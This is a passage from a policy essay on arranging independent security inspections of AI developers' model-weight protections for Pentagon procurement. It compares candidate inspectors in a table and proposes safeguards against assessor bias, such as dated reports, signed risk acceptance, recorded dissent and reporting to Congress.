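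Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for longer than most government bodies. It has no stake in the Pentagon's purchases, but it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services, so it has a milder form of the same conflict of interest. It also has no legal power over American data centres, and the US government might not want foreign officials to study their defences.

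Outside evaluators have recently gained much closer access to developers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

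OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These organisations are known for studying how models behave and work internally. They don't specialise in protecting data centres from spies.

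The comparison with bank examiners is useful but incomplete, because the law entitles examiners to see a bank's books, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access may hesitate to publish very damaging findings. Also, few private evaluators are likely to know which developer a foreign intelligence service is trying to break into.

| Candidate | Independence from the purchase | Independence from the developer | Skill and clearances | Power to compel |
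|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | High | Medium, since it needs consent | Strong on models and able to work with secrets, unproven on weight security | None known |
| Separate Pentagon office | Low to medium | High | Potentially the best | High, if contracts provide for it |
| Inspectors general | Medium | High | Cleared, but few AI specialists | Strong for documents |
| GAO | High | High | Cleared, but few AI specialists | Strong for agencies' records, weak over what agencies do |
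| UK AI Security Institute | High for US purchases, medium for British ones | Medium, since it needs consent | Strong on models, limited access to US secrets | None over US developers |
| METR and other outside evaluators | High | Low to medium, since developers grant access | Strong on models, little access to intelligence | None |

These scores are judgments, and a change in the law could alter several of them. No candidate scores well in every column, but the Pentagon could combine their strengths. It could require developers by contract to admit CAISI's inspectors, and the NSA could lend CAISI some specialists. The Pentagon would then compel access, but CAISI would write the findings. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act leaves the choice of inspector open, so the Pentagon could probably do this under existing law.

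The borrowed specialists would still have a conflict of interest, because they would expect to return to an agency that uses the models. Postings of several years would help, as would having CAISI decide their promotions during that time. GAO could check every year whether the inspectors had been free to report what they found, much as the auditors did at the Huawei centre.

### Safeguards that need no new body

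An agency that keeps assessing its own vendors can still make bias harder to act on. The six measures below address different steps in the argument for expecting bias, so several together should work better than any one alone.

The assessors could finish and date their report before anyone makes or announces a decision on deployment, so that they can't adjust a finding to fit a decision they already know. Hegseth promised Grok to the whole department before the Pentagon agreed to run it on classified networks, and Michael signed the risk assessment of Anthropic three days after Hegseth announced the designation. A dated report would have made the order of events obvious in both cases.

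Assessors may still guess what their superiors want and avoid bad findings by not looking for them. To make this harder, the report should follow a fixed form. It could list each place where the developer keeps the weights, with either a finding or the words "not examined". An agency that had inspected only its own cloud service would then have to write "not examined" beside the training cluster.

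Signed risk acceptance is for cases where an official overrules a sound finding. Officials already sign for the systems they authorize, and they could also sign a statement about the model's weights, such as "Inspectors think a state could steal this model, and we are deploying it because the mission can't wait." The public might never see the statement, but a later investigator would know who had decided what. Requiring a signature should also reduce the pressure on assessors to soften their reports.

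A second signature from an office that doesn't use the model, such as the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, would make it more likely that someone considered the harm a theft could do outside the agency.

Being able to put dissent on record helps assessors whose superiors want the product. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for employees to file a "differing professional opinion" and get a written answer. A Pentagon assessor could use a similar procedure if a superior removed the word "critical" from a report.

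Some assessors will keep quiet anyway, because the superior they would contradict also decides their next post. Automatically sending each dissent to the inspector general would at least prevent that superior from suppressing it, but would also produce some false alarms.

Reporting findings to Congress makes them harder to conceal. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its cooling tests from the committee that oversaw it, so a general duty to keep Congress informed isn't enough. A rule could require the assessors to send every serious finding to named committees within, say, 30 days, without needing the secretary's approval. Members of Congress would then know what to ask about at hearings.

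A report on a developer's weak points could help a thief. The Huawei board dealt with this risk by publishing its overall conclusions and the types of flaw, while the centre sent the details only to those who needed them. Similarly, Congress could receive a secret report on a training cluster while the public receives a short verdict. Even a verdict reveals something, so the agency might delay publishing a bad one, within a time limit, until the developer has fixed the worst problems.

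If a central body assigns assessors, neither a vendor nor a programme office can choose one it expects to be lenient. CAISI could keep a list of cleared inspection firms, pick one at random for each developer, and pay it from a fund that all the developers pay into. A second firm could repeat part of the work. The Gujarat experiment combined similar features. If only a few firms qualify, a developer might still guess which one it was likely to get.

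Central assignment does not stop an official from reading an accurate report and ignoring it. Having several suppliers, as NSPM-11 requires, helps more because the official can move work to the most secure one. It does not help if all the suppliers have the same weakness.

More suppliers also mean more developers to inspect. A team with 2,000 working hours a year could give four developers 500 hours each, but eight developers only 250. Even 480 hours were not enough for FedRAMP's reviewers to assess GCC High. An agency that adds vendors without adding inspectors may depend less on each vendor but also know less about all of them.

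### What separation costs

The main objection to separate assessors is that they know less about the systems, have less access to information and take longer. An agency engineer who works with Claude or ChatGPT every day may notice a problem that a visiting inspector would miss, and a developer may tell a customer things it wouldn't tell a regulator. If separate assessors miss too much, an independent assessment could be less accurate than a biased one.

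Expertise is the hardest of these losses to avoid. The British review in 2013 found too few skilled people to fill the posts at the Huawei centre, GCHQ and the relevant ministries. The centre still did what the government considered world-class work with about 40 staff. Four units of that size, one for each developer that won an award in 2025, would need about 160 people. If each person cost $400,000 a year, the annual total would be $64 million, or 8 per cent of the awards' combined ceiling.

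The real number might be lower, because the Huawei centre had to analyse dozens of products every year, while an AI developer keeps its most valuable weights in comparatively few places. But even a much smaller inspection service would need money and staff, and the Trump administration has cut both at FedRAMP.

Access is easier to preserve because the buyer can demand it for a separate assessor. A contract could require OpenAI to show CAISI everything it would have shown the Pentagon. The British arrangement went further by keeping the inspectors inside the company. That would suit a developer whose systems change every week. But foreign spies would target the inspectors, and each inspector would need vetting at least as strict as the developer's own engineers receive.

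Separation might make developers more open. A developer wary of the Pentagon since the dispute with Anthropic might speak more freely to CAISI if the contract barred CAISI from sharing details except to help fix a flaw or report a serious danger. The Pentagon could receive a rating for each copy of the weights and a list of serious flaws still unfixed after a deadline. It would then know enough to decide whether to accept the risk, but would have less information to use as leverage.

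Hegseth objected to the testing office on grounds of time. That objection is weaker for weight security than for weapons or models, because inspectors assess the developer and needn't start again for each new release. If a developer released six models a year from the same cluster, one yearly inspection could cover all six, with a short check whenever the developer moved the weights or changed its defences. A model could then meet the Pentagon's 30-day target without a separate inspection.

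The first inspection would take longer, and the military might urgently need the model before it was finished. The Pentagon could deploy the model for a limited period during the inspection, but might then come to depend on it, as agencies did with GCC High. Use could end on a fixed date unless a named official signed to accept the unexamined risk. That would make it harder for dependence on the model to decide its approval before the inspectors had finished.
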